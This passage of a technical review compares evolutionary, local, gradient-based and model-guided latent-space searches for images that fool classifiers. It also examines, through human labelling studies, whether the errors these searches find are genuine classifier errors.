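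Successful runs also tend to be short. In Doldo and colleagues' tests on 12 robust classifiers, the median successful attack took two or three steps, although the limit was 1,000. A few images took far longer, so stopping every run after ten steps would miss some errors.

An exact repetition is a more reliable sign of failure. In the two-valley example, if every step is exactly 0.1 long in the downhill direction, a code starting from 0.25 moves right until it reaches 1.95, returns to 1.85, and then alternates between the two forever. The search first revisits a code at step 18, and because each step depends only on the current code, all later steps must repeat too. Doldo and colleagues save a short fingerprint of every point and end the run when one recurs. In their pixel attacks, the cycles formed at the edge of the permitted region, where the search kept stepping out and being pushed back.

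Ending runs this way gave exactly the same accuracy figures as running all 1,000 steps. It cut the number of steps by about 90% on four of five ImageNet classifiers and by 42% on the fifth. On two CIFAR-100 classifiers, few cycles formed and the reduction was less than 2%.

The test works only if the search has a fixed step size and no randomness or memory. Most latent searches use Adam, and Shaar and colleagues also resize the image at random, so a code can recur without the rest of the run repeating. Croce and Hein's attack uses a looser test that suits such searches better. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. With cross-entropy, it beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 classifiers. Doldo and colleagues later found the fixed-step attack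 stronger on five of their seven classifiers, so adapting the step size does not always give a better result.

Comparing the final margins from several runs of a latent search is more informative than looking at any one of them. If the margins differ widely, as in the two-valley example, it makes sense to try more starting points. If they are all about the same positive value, changing the target class or widening the permitted region is more likely to help.

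## Do population-based and model-guided searches find more?

A search that keeps only one candidate loses nearly all the information from its earlier queries when it restarts. Population-based searches keep many latent codes and combine them, while model-guided searches use every earlier query to predict where the classifier will fail. Either approach could find errors that restarts miss. Published comparisons mostly favour these methods, but the two most relevant to attacks do not include gradient descent on the latent code.

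### Evolving a population of codes

Nesmachnow and Toutouh attacked a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) and a classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Their generators take a class label as well as a code, so every image has an intended class. For each class, the evolutionary algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a population of codes from the standard normal prior, 50 for digits and 100 for photographs.
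2. Decode every code, run the classifier on the images and compute a fitness for each one.
3. Choose parents by tournament: pick three codes at random and take the fittest.
4. With a probability of 0.75 for digits and 0.9 for photographs, cross two parents by cutting both codes at the same two places and swapping the middle segments. Cuts after the first and third numbers turn (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8) into (1, 6, 7, 4) and (5, 2, 3, 8).
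5. Mutate the offspring by adding standard normal noise, with a probability of 0.1. In the software they used, this probability applies to each number separately.
6. Let parents and offspring compete for places in the next generation. Return to step 2, for 400 generations in all.

They tried two fitness functions. Let p₁ and p₂ be the classifier's highest and second-highest confidences, and p_k its confidence in the intended class. The functions are

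f₁ = 1 − p₁ and f₂ = 1 − (p₁ − p₂) + 1 − p_k.

The first rewards images that leave the classifier unsure among all the classes. The second rewards images for which the top two classes score closely and the classifier has low confidence in the intended class. This table lists both values for an image that should show a 3, along with the margin that most gradient attacks lower.

| Classifier's output | f₁ | f₂ | Margin |
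|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with 99%, 9 with 1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 9 with 99%, 3 with 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 | −0.98 |
| 3 with 51%, 9 with 49% | 0.49 | 1.47 | 0.02 |
| 5 with 50%, 9 with 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 |

f₁ can't tell a confident error from a confident correct answer. f₂ can, but it scores a confident error below an image that the classifier still gets narrowly right. Both functions therefore push the population towards indecision, and errors come as a by-product.

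As a by-product, the search produced many images that fooled the classifier. With f₁, 24% of the digit images and 58% of the photographs did so, and with f₂, 35% and 75% did. The totals behind these percentages are unexplained. Fifty codes over 400 generations, in 30 runs for each of ten digits, come to 6 million images, but the 35% is a share of 1.5 million. For photographs, the settings give 12 million images, but the 75% implies a total of about 4 million. Codes that survive unchanged from one generation to the next may account for the gap. As shares of the full 6 million and 12 million, the f₂ rates would be about 9% and 25%.

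Finding more errors did not always mean finding more kinds of error. On the digit 3, f₂ produced 108,399 errors and f₁ produced 58,512. But the errors from f₁ covered six wrong classes, while those from f₂ covered four and never included 0 or 7. On aeroplanes, f₂ again found more errors overall, but the classifier labelled only 397 of them as cars, compared with 4,835 for f₁.

### Evolution against restarted local search

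For comparison, Nesmachnow and Toutouh ran a local search that keeps one code, mutates it with noise of standard deviation 1, and restarts after 1,000 evaluations without improvement. It used f₂ and the same number of evaluations as the evolutionary algorithm. The gains below are relative to this local search.

| Intended class | Evolutionary | Local search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 31,555 | 29,029 | 9% |
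| Digit 3 | 108,399 | 88,217 | 23% |
| Digit 6 | 9,622 | 3,711 | 159% |
| Digit 9 | 1,698 | 720 | 136% |
| All digits | 523,273 | 410,017 | 27.6% |
| Dog | 343,726 | 266,413 | 29% |
| Car | 314,822 | 202,803 | 55% |
| All photographs | 2,990,348 | 2,193,465 | 36.3% |

Nesmachnow and Toutouh report smaller improvements, 21.64% for digits and 26.65% for photographs, because they divide the difference by the evolutionary algorithm's total. The evolutionary algorithm did better on all 20 classes, and its relative gain was largest on 6 and 9, the digits with the fewest errors. A search that is better at finding rare errors should show this pattern. The result for 6 is weak evidence, though, because its runs varied by more than the difference between the two methods.

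The count includes every misclassified image that a run produced. Once one code in the population fools the classifier, many of its descendants will too, and fifty slightly different versions of the same misclassified 3 count as fifty errors. The count also puts searches that restart at a disadvantage. A local search that leaves an exhausted region has to use evaluations on images that the classifier gets right, while a population that has settled in one region of errors keeps adding to its total. The difference would hardly matter to an evaluator who needed only one error per class, because even on the digit 9 the local search found an average of 24 errors per run.

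The size of the mutation is a bigger problem for the comparison. Suppose the fitness rises steadily towards a single best code at a distance of 14.1, the typical distance between two random codes of 100 numbers. If the local search adds standard normal noise to all 100 numbers, only about one proposal in 4,000 lands closer to the best code. Nearly four starts out of five would reach the limit of 1,000 evaluations without any improvement, and the local search would be little better than random sampling. With noise a tenth as large, more than one proposal in three is an improvement. If the search mutates only a tenth of the numbers, as the evolutionary algorithm does, about one proposal in six is. Nesmachnow and Toutouh do not say which numbers their local search mutates.

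The evolutionary algorithm uses the same noise but also swaps segments between parent codes. As its population becomes more alike, these swaps change the codes only a little. Some of its advantage may therefore come from being able to take small steps, which a local search could also take with a smaller σ. Nesmachnow and Toutouh compared 81 combinations of settings for the evolutionary algorithm but report no such tuning for the competing method.

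The experiment lacks two other baselines. Random codes from the prior would have shown how often these classifiers mislabel images from these generators without any search. Gradient descent would have tested the paper's criticism of deterministic search, and it was possible because both classifiers and both generators are ordinary neural networks. The experiment supports only the claim that this evolutionary algorithm produces about a third more misclassified images than this local search.

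### Evolution without the target's output

Nesmachnow and Toutouh build on earlier work by Clare and Correia (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples through Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks*, whose genetic algorithm never consults a classifier while it searches. It looks instead at the discriminator, the network that learned to tell the GAN's images from real ones. The fitness is

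f(z) = 1 − |L_D(G(z)) − 0.5|,

where L_D is the discriminator's loss. A loss of 0.5 is meant to mark an image on the borderline between real and fake. Only afterwards does a digit classifier filter the results. An image enters the pool of candidates if its loss is within 0.01 of the target and the classifier gives a wrong label with more than 50% confidence.

Each run evolved 100 codes for each of the ten digits over 40 generations, producing 40,000 images and an average of about 616 candidates. Of these candidates, 82% also fooled a separate network, and 83% fooled one trained with defensive distillation, which is meant to make networks harder to attack. Most of the errors were therefore not specific to the classifier used for filtering.

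It is less clear that the fitness function led the search to these errors. For the digit 0, the first three generations usually contained no candidates, and later generations contained more. But mutation added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to about 13 of the code's 128 numbers. One such mutation lengthens a typical code from 11.3 to about 15.6, and a second to about 19, well outside the range the generator had trained on. Errors could have become more common simply because the codes drifted out of that range. Clare and Correia did find images of noise and of other digits in the pool, though they judged them to be few.

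Later work credits Clare and Correia's paper with results it doesn't contain. Nesmachnow and Toutouh cite it for success rates of 25–30% on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, but its experiments used only digits. *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* (2026) lists it among studies in which evolutionary algorithms outperformed gradient methods such as Adam, but Clare and Correia ran no other search and left such a comparison for future work.

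### Closing in on the nearest change of label

A population also helps when the search has no slope to follow. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, wanted images as close as possible to a given one but with a different label. Their system, SINVAD, encodes the seed image with a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder whose codes roughly follow a normal prior. It then minimises

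f(i) = |E(i) − E(i₀)| if the label has changed, and ∞ if it has not,

where i₀ is the seed image and E the encoder. Every image with the original label has the same infinite fitness, so a local search starting at the seed has nothing to guide its small steps. The genetic algorithm starts wide instead. It adds standard normal noise to all the numbers of the seed's code, which for their 400-number digit codes means moving by about 20. Codes that changed the label survive, and crossover combines them. The program then finds the coordinates that differ from the seed and resets some of them, so that the survivors move back towards the original image.

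SINVAD's search resembles the shrinking search of Zhao and colleagues, but it builds new codes from good ones it has already found instead of drawing fresh random directions. Kang and colleagues also used hill climbing, for a different goal that did provide a graded score. For changing labels, they preferred the genetic algorithm because it gave smaller changes, but they published no figures for that comparison.

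The search ends near the classifier's decision boundary. For 10,000 digit images from the search, the classifier's two highest confidences differed by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.996 for real test images. For photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the difference was 0.04 for images from the search and 0.20 for real ones. About 300 participants per collection also rated how much each image resembled its original class and the class on the other side of the boundary. They compared four versions of each image: the unaltered one, SINVAD's, and those from two pixel attacks. SINVAD's version was the most ambiguous for 55% of the digits and 58% of the handwritten letters. This makes SINVAD useful for exploring where a classifier's boundaries lie, but if an image could be a 4 or a 9, neither label is good evidence of an error.

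Kang and colleagues also used the count in a way that avoids the problem of near-duplicates. They started 1,000 searches from images of one class, all aiming for the same other class, and counted how many succeeded. Each search adds at most one to the total, however many misclassified images it passes through. The success rate then measures how easily the classifier confuses the two classes. To test this, they deliberately mislabelled part of the training data for pairs of classes that the classifier rarely confused. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, the success rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the amount of mislabelling, compared with 0.53 for the error rate on ordinary test digits.

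### Gradients and evolution on the same task

None of these studies compares evolution with gradient descent. *Inspirational Adversarial Image Generation* (Rozière, Riviere and colleagues, 2019) compares them on a related task, finding the 512-number latent code whose image best matches a given picture. The "adversarial" in the title refers to the GAN, since the work attacks no classifier. The loss combined differences in pixels and in a trained network's internal features with penalties for codes of atypical vector length and for images that the discriminator scored as unrealistic.

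By that loss, gradient methods did much better than the others. The best was L-BFGS, which uses the changes between successive gradients to estimate how the loss surface curves. When the target was a face from outside the training collection, L-BFGS reached a loss of 19.6, compared with 25.5 for Adam, between 46 and 50 for two evolutionary methods and 64.0 for random sampling. The order was the same when the generator had made the target, so that a perfect match existed. The searches covered 512 dimensions, with a loss that Rozière and colleagues describe as highly non-convex. Critics expect gradient methods to fail under these conditions.

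People's judgments of similarity did not match the loss. For each of 100 targets, five participants picked the result that looked most like the target. Each entry shows how often they picked that method's image.

| Method | Candidates kept | Faces | Textures | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | One | 29.2% | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| Adam | One | 37.2% | 20.1% | 20.9% |
| DOPO | One | 15.6% | 26.4% | 41.2% |
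| 2PDE | A population | 18.0% | 36.0% | 26.3% |

Gradient methods did better on faces, and evolutionary methods did better on textures and clothes, which were harder to match. Rozière and colleagues suggest that evolutionary algorithms tend to settle on broad, stable optima, while gradient methods can end in narrow ones. L-BFGS may also have lowered the loss so effectively that it reached points where the loss didn't match human judgement. The two explanations are compatible, and the study doesn't distinguish between them.

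DOPO, the best method for clothes, is an evolution strategy with one parent and one offspring, so it holds a single code rather than a population. At each step it replaces each number in the code with a probability of 1 in 512, drawing the new value from the standard normal distribution, and keeps the result if the loss falls. Because it draws new values from the prior instead of adding noise to the old ones, repeated mutations don't keep increasing the code's norm. On this evidence, how a search proposes new codes can matter more than how many it keeps.

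In an attack, the classifier's margin measures exactly whether an image fools the classifier, so a lower loss is real progress towards fooling it. But a strong optimiser could also make the image look less like its intended class, a harm similar to the one it caused with textures.

The timings help in comparing the searches at equal computing time. A gradient step took about five times as long as an evaluation without gradients. At that rate, the 20,000 evaluations in one of Nesmachnow and Toutouh's evolutionary runs on digits would take as long as about 4,000 gradient steps, enough for 8 to 40 descents of the length Song and colleagues used in their attacks.

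### Learning where the failures are

Model-guided searches are designed to make each query more useful. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) describes a method, ATLAS, that learns a map from latent codes to the classifier's margin and uses it to choose the next query. Unlike most attacks, ATLAS is designed to recover the whole region of codes that make the classifier fail, and a representative sample of them.

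The map is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score μ for every code and an uncertainty σ for each prediction. The uncertainty is small near codes already queried and large far from them. The score is the classifier's raw score for a chosen wrong class minus its highest raw score for any other class, so a code is a failure when its score is zero or more. The probability that an untested code is a failure is P = Φ(μ/σ). For a code with a predicted score of −1 and an uncertainty of 1, this is 16%.

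ATLAS works in rounds:

1. Query a set of codes spread uniformly over the permitted region and set them aside.
2. Fit the map to all the other queries so far.
3. Fit a second model to the map's errors on the codes set aside, and subtract its predictions from the map. This corrects the map everywhere at once.
4. Choose small boxes in the latent space to explore. Some lie where the map predicts a score near zero, on the edge of a region of failures, and others where it predicts failures. A further term keeps the boxes apart.
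5. Query codes inside each box, add the results to the data, and return to step 2 until the queries run out.

Two formulas rank the places for a box:

boundary: c·β·σ − |μ|, and interior: βσ + βσ·P(1 − P) + w·P.

Gibson and colleagues use β = 1.96, with c = 2 and w = 40 as default weights. For a code with an uncertainty of 0.5 and a predicted score of 0, the boundary value is 1.96 and the interior value is 21.2. For a code with the same uncertainty and a predicted score of 2, the values are −0.04 and 41.0. The boundary rule therefore ranks the first code higher, because its label is in doubt, while the interior rule ranks the second higher, because it almost certainly fools the classifier.

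They tested ATLAS on five classifiers with 650 queries per attack. For each classifier, they chose 20 pairs of an intended class and a wrong class for the classifier to return. The codes for digits and CIFAR-10 had only 32 numbers, because they retrained those generators for the purpose. All the rival methods searched the same latent space:

- NES estimates a gradient from the scores of randomly nudged codes.
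- SignHunter estimates only whether each number in the code should go up or down.
- Bayesian optimisation also learns a model of the scores but uses it to look for a single success, and it stopped as soon as it found one.
- Uniform sampling tries codes at random.

Gibson and colleagues describe the resulting failures with two measures besides their number. Spread is the average distance between two failures. Spacing is the average distance from a failure to its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread. A set of 100 failures in two tight clusters far apart has a high spread but a spacing near zero. These are the results for a standard digit classifier:

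| Method | Pairs with a success | Queries to first success | Failures found | Spread | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 95% | 164 | 174 | 1.94 | 0.63 |
| NES | 75% | 181 | 226 | 1.14 | 0.58 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 60 | 255 | 2.99 | 0.27 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 100% | 36 | One by design | – | – |
| Uniform sampling | 26% | 408 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.92 |

NES found 30% more failures than ATLAS, but they were much closer together. Once NES has fooled the classifier, it keeps climbing from the same place, so its later failures are mostly variations on the first. The approximate distance from one failure to the next, calculated as spread times spacing, was 1.2 for ATLAS, 0.7 for NES and 0.8 for SignHunter. SignHunter's failures extended further than ATLAS's but were clustered, probably because flipping the direction of one number while holding the others fixed produces a code similar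 to the previous one.

The next table covers the remaining classifiers. Each cell gives the share of pairs with a success, the number of failures, the spread and the spacing. "Robust" classifiers were trained on pixel-level adversarial examples.

| Classifier | ATLAS | NES | SignHunter | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95%, 72, 1.51, 0.63 | 65%, 94, 1.18, 0.57 | 100%, 257, 2.92, 0.27 | 60%, 5, 2.23, 0.88 |
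| CIFAR-10, robust | 100%, 203, 1.88, 0.57 | 95%, 283, 1.24, 0.52 | 100%, 307, 3.00, 0.24 | 85%, 11, 2.24, 0.87 |
| ImageNet, standard | 85%, 86, 3.33, 0.65 | 90%, 176, 2.41, 0.63 | 95%, 184, 2.47, 0.31 | 60%, 19, 4.49, 0.93 |
| ImageNet, robust | 100%, 115, 3.82, 0.55 | 85%, 145, 2.43, 0.61 | 85%, 195, 3.37, 0.26 | 55%, 15, 4.48, 0.93 |

On every classifier, ATLAS had a wider spread than NES and better spacing than SignHunter. On four of the five, it also covered the range of scores most evenly, from codes that barely fool the classifier to codes that fool it decisively. On the standard ImageNet classifier, NES covered the range more evenly, succeeded on more pairs, found twice as many failures and had almost the same spacing, so ATLAS led it only on spread. Gibson and colleagues' claim that ATLAS distributes its failures far better than any other method is too strong for that classifier.

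Different methods worked best for finding one failure quickly and for mapping many. Bayesian optimisation typically needed between 36 and 130 queries for its first success, and ATLAS between 83 and 229. ATLAS uses some of its early queries on codes that are likely to improve its map, which delays the first success but helps later. An attacker who wants one working image can therefore stop at the first success, while someone auditing a classifier has reason to keep searching.

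A map can also reveal patterns that a single image can't. The stingray pictures that ATLAS got the ImageNet classifier to label as great white sharks all showed open ocean, which suggests that the classifier was relying on the background.

The learned map takes time to compute, so it is worth using only when the number of queries must be kept low. The slowest ATLAS run took 37 minutes, while no run of NES or SignHunter took more than two minutes. Bayesian optimisation was slower still. Gibson and colleagues stopped two of its runs after about 12 hours, before either had used up its 650 queries, and counted them as failures.

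All the methods found more failures on the robust CIFAR-10 classifier than on the standard one, and ATLAS found nearly three times as many. Training against pixel attacks evidently did not protect the robust classifier from a latent search, much as Buzhinsky and colleagues found for classifiers of faces and scenes. The results were mixed on ImageNet, where ATLAS and SignHunter found more failures on the robust classifier but NES and uniform sampling found fewer.

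### Count against coverage

For images, nobody knows the true extent of the failures, so Gibson and colleagues first tried ATLAS on mathematical functions with many peaks and valleys, where they could check the map. They defined the highest 5% of values as failures. With codes of 100 numbers and 650 queries, the map correctly marked between 19% and 41% of the failing codes, depending on the function, and between 53% and 61% of the codes it marked as failures did fail. This is far better than chance, but the map is still rough. On one function, the map correctly marked 0.2% of the failures without the correction in step 3, and 20% with 50 queries set aside for it. The number of dimensions therefore remains a difficulty for a learned map, more than for a search that can follow gradients, and most of the image tests avoided it by using short codes.

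The same experiments show that a count can be badly misleading. Gibson and colleagues compared the full ATLAS method, which uses two types of box, with versions that used only one type, on the Rastrigin function.

| Boxes used | Queries that were failures | Failing codes that the map recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Interior only | 91% | 0.6% |
| Boundary only | 1.5% | 16% |
| Both | 50% | 19% |

The version with interior boxes only finds by far the most failures, but it does so by finding one region of failures and staying there, and it learns almost nothing about the rest of the space. The result was similar on another function, where 91% of its queries failed but it recognised only 0.8% of failures. A population that converges on one kind of faulty 3 would also produce a high count, so the totals of Nesmachnow and Toutouh are weak evidence of how many different errors they found.

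Restarts would be a simple way to spread out the failures that a trajectory-based search finds, but Gibson and colleagues did not test them. On the digit classifier, NES typically needed 181 queries to find its first failure, so restarting it after each one might have produced three or four well-separated failures within the budget. That is far fewer than 174, but those 174 failures aren't all different flaws. The comparison also leaves out gradient descent and an evolutionary algorithm, so it doesn't show how ATLAS would rank against them.

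Newer test generators build some of the variety into the search. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) pairs each starting image with several "anchor" images from other classes, and each pair defines a direction in the latent space. Starting from 100 correctly classified images, with 10,000 tests for each, it found at least one failure for every image. It reports this separately from the total number and diversity of failures, because a few easy images could supply most of the total. Mimicry, a baseline in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), also blends pairs of codes and optimises the weights of the blend. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) compared mixing codes under the control of a binary search with a more random method that pulls codes towards the average.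 Mixing, the more directed method, exposed more errors on digits, clothes and CIFAR-10, and its images were more varied and more often valid.

Gradients can also help a search find a wider range of results. Quality-diversity methods divide the possible results into cells by chosen features and keep the best result in each cell. For digits, the features might be the slant and thickness of the strokes, and the best result would be the code with the lowest margin. *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* notes that most evolutionary work on latent spaces maximises a single score without explicitly seeking this kind of diversity. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) added gradients of both the score and the features, which can steer the search towards empty cells. In the latent space of the image generator StyleGAN, this method significantly outperformed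 quality-diversity methods that don't use gradients. The task was generating images, not attacking a classifier, but an attacker with the classifier's weights could use the margin as the score.

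## Are the inputs that the search finds really errors of the classifier?

A latent search counts a success whenever the classifier's label differs from the intended class, even when the generated image doesn't show that class. If the generator draws an 8 instead of a 3, a classifier that returns "8" is right, and if it draws a smudge, every digit label is wrong.

Such cases can outnumber the real errors even among random codes. Suppose the generator draws something other than the intended class for a share g of codes, and the classifier errs on a share e of the remaining images. If the classifier never returns the intended class for a badly drawn image, real errors make up

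(1 − g)e / [(1 − g)e + g]

of all the apparent errors. With g = 2% and e = 5%, this is 71%. With a better classifier, for which e = 0.5%, it is only 20%. A search changes these proportions, because it looks for negative margins wherever they occur, but there is some evidence that the pattern persists. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, cite earlier work of their own in which images that fooled a good classifier were more likely to be invalid than images that fooled a poor one.

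### What the success rates of Song and colleagues measure

Song and colleagues report success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% against two certified digit classifiers. Like their other rates for latent-space search, these measure validity, which is the share of already misclassified images that people assigned to the intended class. Each rate covers 1,000 images of each digit.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, labelled each image. They could choose a digit, or "N/A" if the image was not legitimate or belonged to no class. The majority choice became the image's label. The same procedure gave the correct label for 99.6% of real digits, so careless labelling explains little of the shortfall.

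The share of valid inputs varied widely by digit. Against one classifier, 96.8% of the 8s were valid but only 48.3% of the 1s, so the annotators did not see a 1 in most of the "1s" that it had apparently misclassified. Against the other, 57.3% of the 1s were valid. A 1 is a single stroke, and a little extra ink can probably turn it into another digit. Without the 1s, the averages for the two classifiers would be 90.8% and 92.3%.

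Counting only the intended digit makes the rates slightly too low. If an image is generated as a 0, people read it as a 6 and the classifier labels it a 7, the classifier is still wrong. The image fits Song and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, but they count it as a failed attack. But majority votes hide disagreement between annotators, and all five agreed on only about half of the images.

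Song and colleagues report these rates alongside the certified limits on pixel attacks, 35.0% and 5.8%. The limits are shares of existing digits that an attacker might be able to alter, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The new images don't break the certificates either, because the certificates don't cover them. Even a certificate for a generated image would prove only that small perturbations don't change the prediction, not that the prediction is right.

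Zhao and colleagues asked people whether altered digits looked handwritten. They altered each of 20 digits once to fool a random forest and once to fool LeNet, and collected 13 responses to each question. The altered digit looked handwritten in 88% of responses for the forest and 71% for LeNet, the more accurate classifier. In 78% of responses, people found the changes against LeNet more natural than those of a one-step pixel attack. But a 5 that has become a neat 3 also looks handwritten, so none of these figures measures how often the altered digits kept their original class. Their sentence survey, with only four responses to each question, has the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues admit that they assume small changes to the latent code preserve the class, and that large changes sometimes don't.

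### Recognisable, but of another class

Riccio and Tonella separately measured whether an input is valid, meaning that a person can confidently give it some label from the task, and whether that label is still the original one. They ran five testing tools on classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each of the two digit tasks, and the tools that could handle photographs also produced 20 misclassified photographs each. The digit images were supposed to show a 5 and the photographs a pizza. Of the 220 people who took part, two assessed each image, and the researchers discarded any image if its two assessors disagreed about whether it was recognisable.

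Each cell gives the share of images that people recognised, followed by the share of those that kept their class.

| Tool | What it changes | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels, slightly | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| DeepXplore | Pixels, more strongly | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DeepJanus | The outline in a vector drawing | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |
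| Feature Perturbations | Outputs of a generator's first layers | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| SINVAD | Latent code | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |

SINVAD, the system of Kang and colleagues, is the only one of the five that searches latent codes directly. Nearly all its house-number images looked like house numbers, but 91% of the recognisable ones had turned into a different digit. For photographs, the two judges agreed on only 10 of the 20 pictures, and in four of those 10 they saw no real object. Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD does worse because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it lets values inside the generator leave the range they had during training.

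House numbers are also hard to read at 32 × 32 pixels. Even DLFuzz, which makes only slight changes, preserved the class of only half of them, according to the judges. Showing the judges unaltered house numbers as well would have revealed how much of the loss comes from the search and how much from their difficulty with blurred pictures.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with variational autoencoders (VAEs), GANs and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. They started from 100 codes per task and kept those whose images the classifier labelled correctly. An evolutionary algorithm then lowered the margin until it became negative, while keeping every number in the code within the range seen for that generator. Two people judged each result, and 364 people took part in total.

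The table shows the image counts at each stage of the process for the larger of two step sizes. Each cell gives the number of images that fooled the classifier, the number that both judges recognised and the number that also kept their class.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
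| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizzas | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

Over all 15 combinations, 1,104 images fooled the classifier, and people confirmed 363 of them, or 33%, as real errors. The true share may be somewhat higher, because images on which the judges disagreed count here as unconfirmed. No type of generator was best everywhere. The diffusion model did well on photographs but badly on digits, perhaps because its original training was on colour pictures. (Maryam and colleagues credit it with up to 32 times as many preserved labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their own counts of 37 and 5 give a factor of about 7.)

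Starting with steps a tenth as large raised the confirmed share only to 38% (271 of 715). Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without clearly harming validity. But their algorithm doubles the step whenever a round brings no improvement, so a search that starts with small steps can still travel far.

These rates are much lower than those of Song and colleagues, whose search also used a GAN with class labels. On house numbers, people accepted 84.2% of Song and colleagues' images but only 18% (15 of 83) of those from the GAN here. The studies differ in their classifiers, generators and rules for counting votes, and in how far the search may move the latent code from its starting point. Song and colleagues used a penalty meant to keep house-number codes very close to their starting points. Such a tight limit probably makes the search fail from more starting points,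 but makes a larger share of the images it does find valid.

### Automatic checks

Asking people is slow, so many evaluators would like to automate the check. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes both manual inspection and scores that measure whether an input keeps its main features.

Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic validators. Each uses an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data and rejects images that the autoencoder reproduces badly, on the assumption that they are unlike the training data. The validators' results matched people's judgments 78% of the time on average, but were sometimes badly wrong. On DeepXplore's digits, one validator rejected 65 of the 75 images that people recognised and accepted all 18 that people did not. Many of those digits had a background that was not completely black, which people ignore but which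 never occurs in the training data.

The validators have the opposite weakness on images from latent search. They accept nearly all of them, because a generator trained on the same data produces familiar local features. Both validators accepted at least 97% of SINVAD's images on every task, including the four photographs without a recognisable object. Neither checks the class, so both also accepted the house numbers that had become other digits. *TestifAI* (2026) finds a similar problem with KID, a score that measures how far a collection of images is from real ones, because recognisable and unrecognisable inputs can get equal scores.

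### Pulling codes towards the average

A generator can also avoid strange images by staying close to its most typical output. Merabishvili and colleagues studied one way of doing this, called truncation, in February 2026. Their generators were versions of StyleGAN2 that take a class label. StyleGAN2 first converts the random code z into an intermediate code w, and truncation moves w towards the average intermediate code w̄:

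w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 the code is unchanged, and at ψ = 0.6 it keeps 60% of its distance from the average. Shrinking z itself this way would make it too short for a normal prior. The intermediate codes follow a different distribution, and moving them towards their average gives more realistic but less varied pictures.

The main search mixes the code of an image with the code of a rival class and uses repeated halving to find the smallest share of the rival that changes the classifier's label. A simpler search only lowers the truncation parameter ψ until the label changes. Each search continued until it had 25 images that passed an automatic screen for similarity to the starting image. Two people who didn't know the settings then decided whether each image was a valid example of its class, and discussed any disagreement.

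Each cell gives the number of valid images out of 25, the number of valid errors per 100 starting codes, and the diversity of the valid images, measured by the average LPIPS difference between them.

| Search | Digits | Clothes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11; 2.2; 0.194 | 23; 5.3; 0.240 | 13; 4.7; 0.424 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20; 4.4; 0.152 | 24; 6.1; 0.166 | 17; 10.8; 0.383 |
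| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17; 3.8; 0.143 | 25; 4.8; 0.170 | 16; 13.6; 0.338 |
| Mixing, ψ chosen for each code | 15; 9.3; 0.252 | 22; 13.0; 0.214 | 13; 5.1; 0.421 |
| Truncation alone | 19; 3.8; 0.156 | 25; 26.9; 0.227 | 16; 6.0; 0.386 |

Without truncation, 14 of the 25 digits failed the human check after passing the automatic screen. Moderate truncation raised the valid share of digits from 44% to 80% and doubled the yield of real errors, while diversity fell by about a fifth. With only 25 images per setting, this increase from 11 to 20 valid images is probably real, but the increase from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance.

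ψ can be chosen separately for each code by lowering it only until the starting image is good enough. This keeps codes that the search would otherwise discard. On digits and clothes it more than doubled the yield compared with no truncation, but on CIFAR-10 it hardly helped. These results don't support the abstract's general claim that mixing beats truncation alone, since on clothes truncation alone needed only 93 codes to find 25 valid errors, fewer than any version of mixing.

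### Weaknesses of the other remedies

A penalty that keeps codes plausible under the prior protects against codes unlike those the generator was trained on, but not against the generator's mistakes on ordinary codes. When Maryam and colleagues sampled 100 random codes for their CIFAR-10 GAN, the classifier gave the intended label to only 69 of the images, whereas it is right on about 86% of real photographs. If it is equally accurate on well-formed generated images, the generator had spoiled about 20 of the 100 before any search began. Buzhinsky and colleagues also saw flaws in about half of their altered faces, although the codes had plausible lengths.

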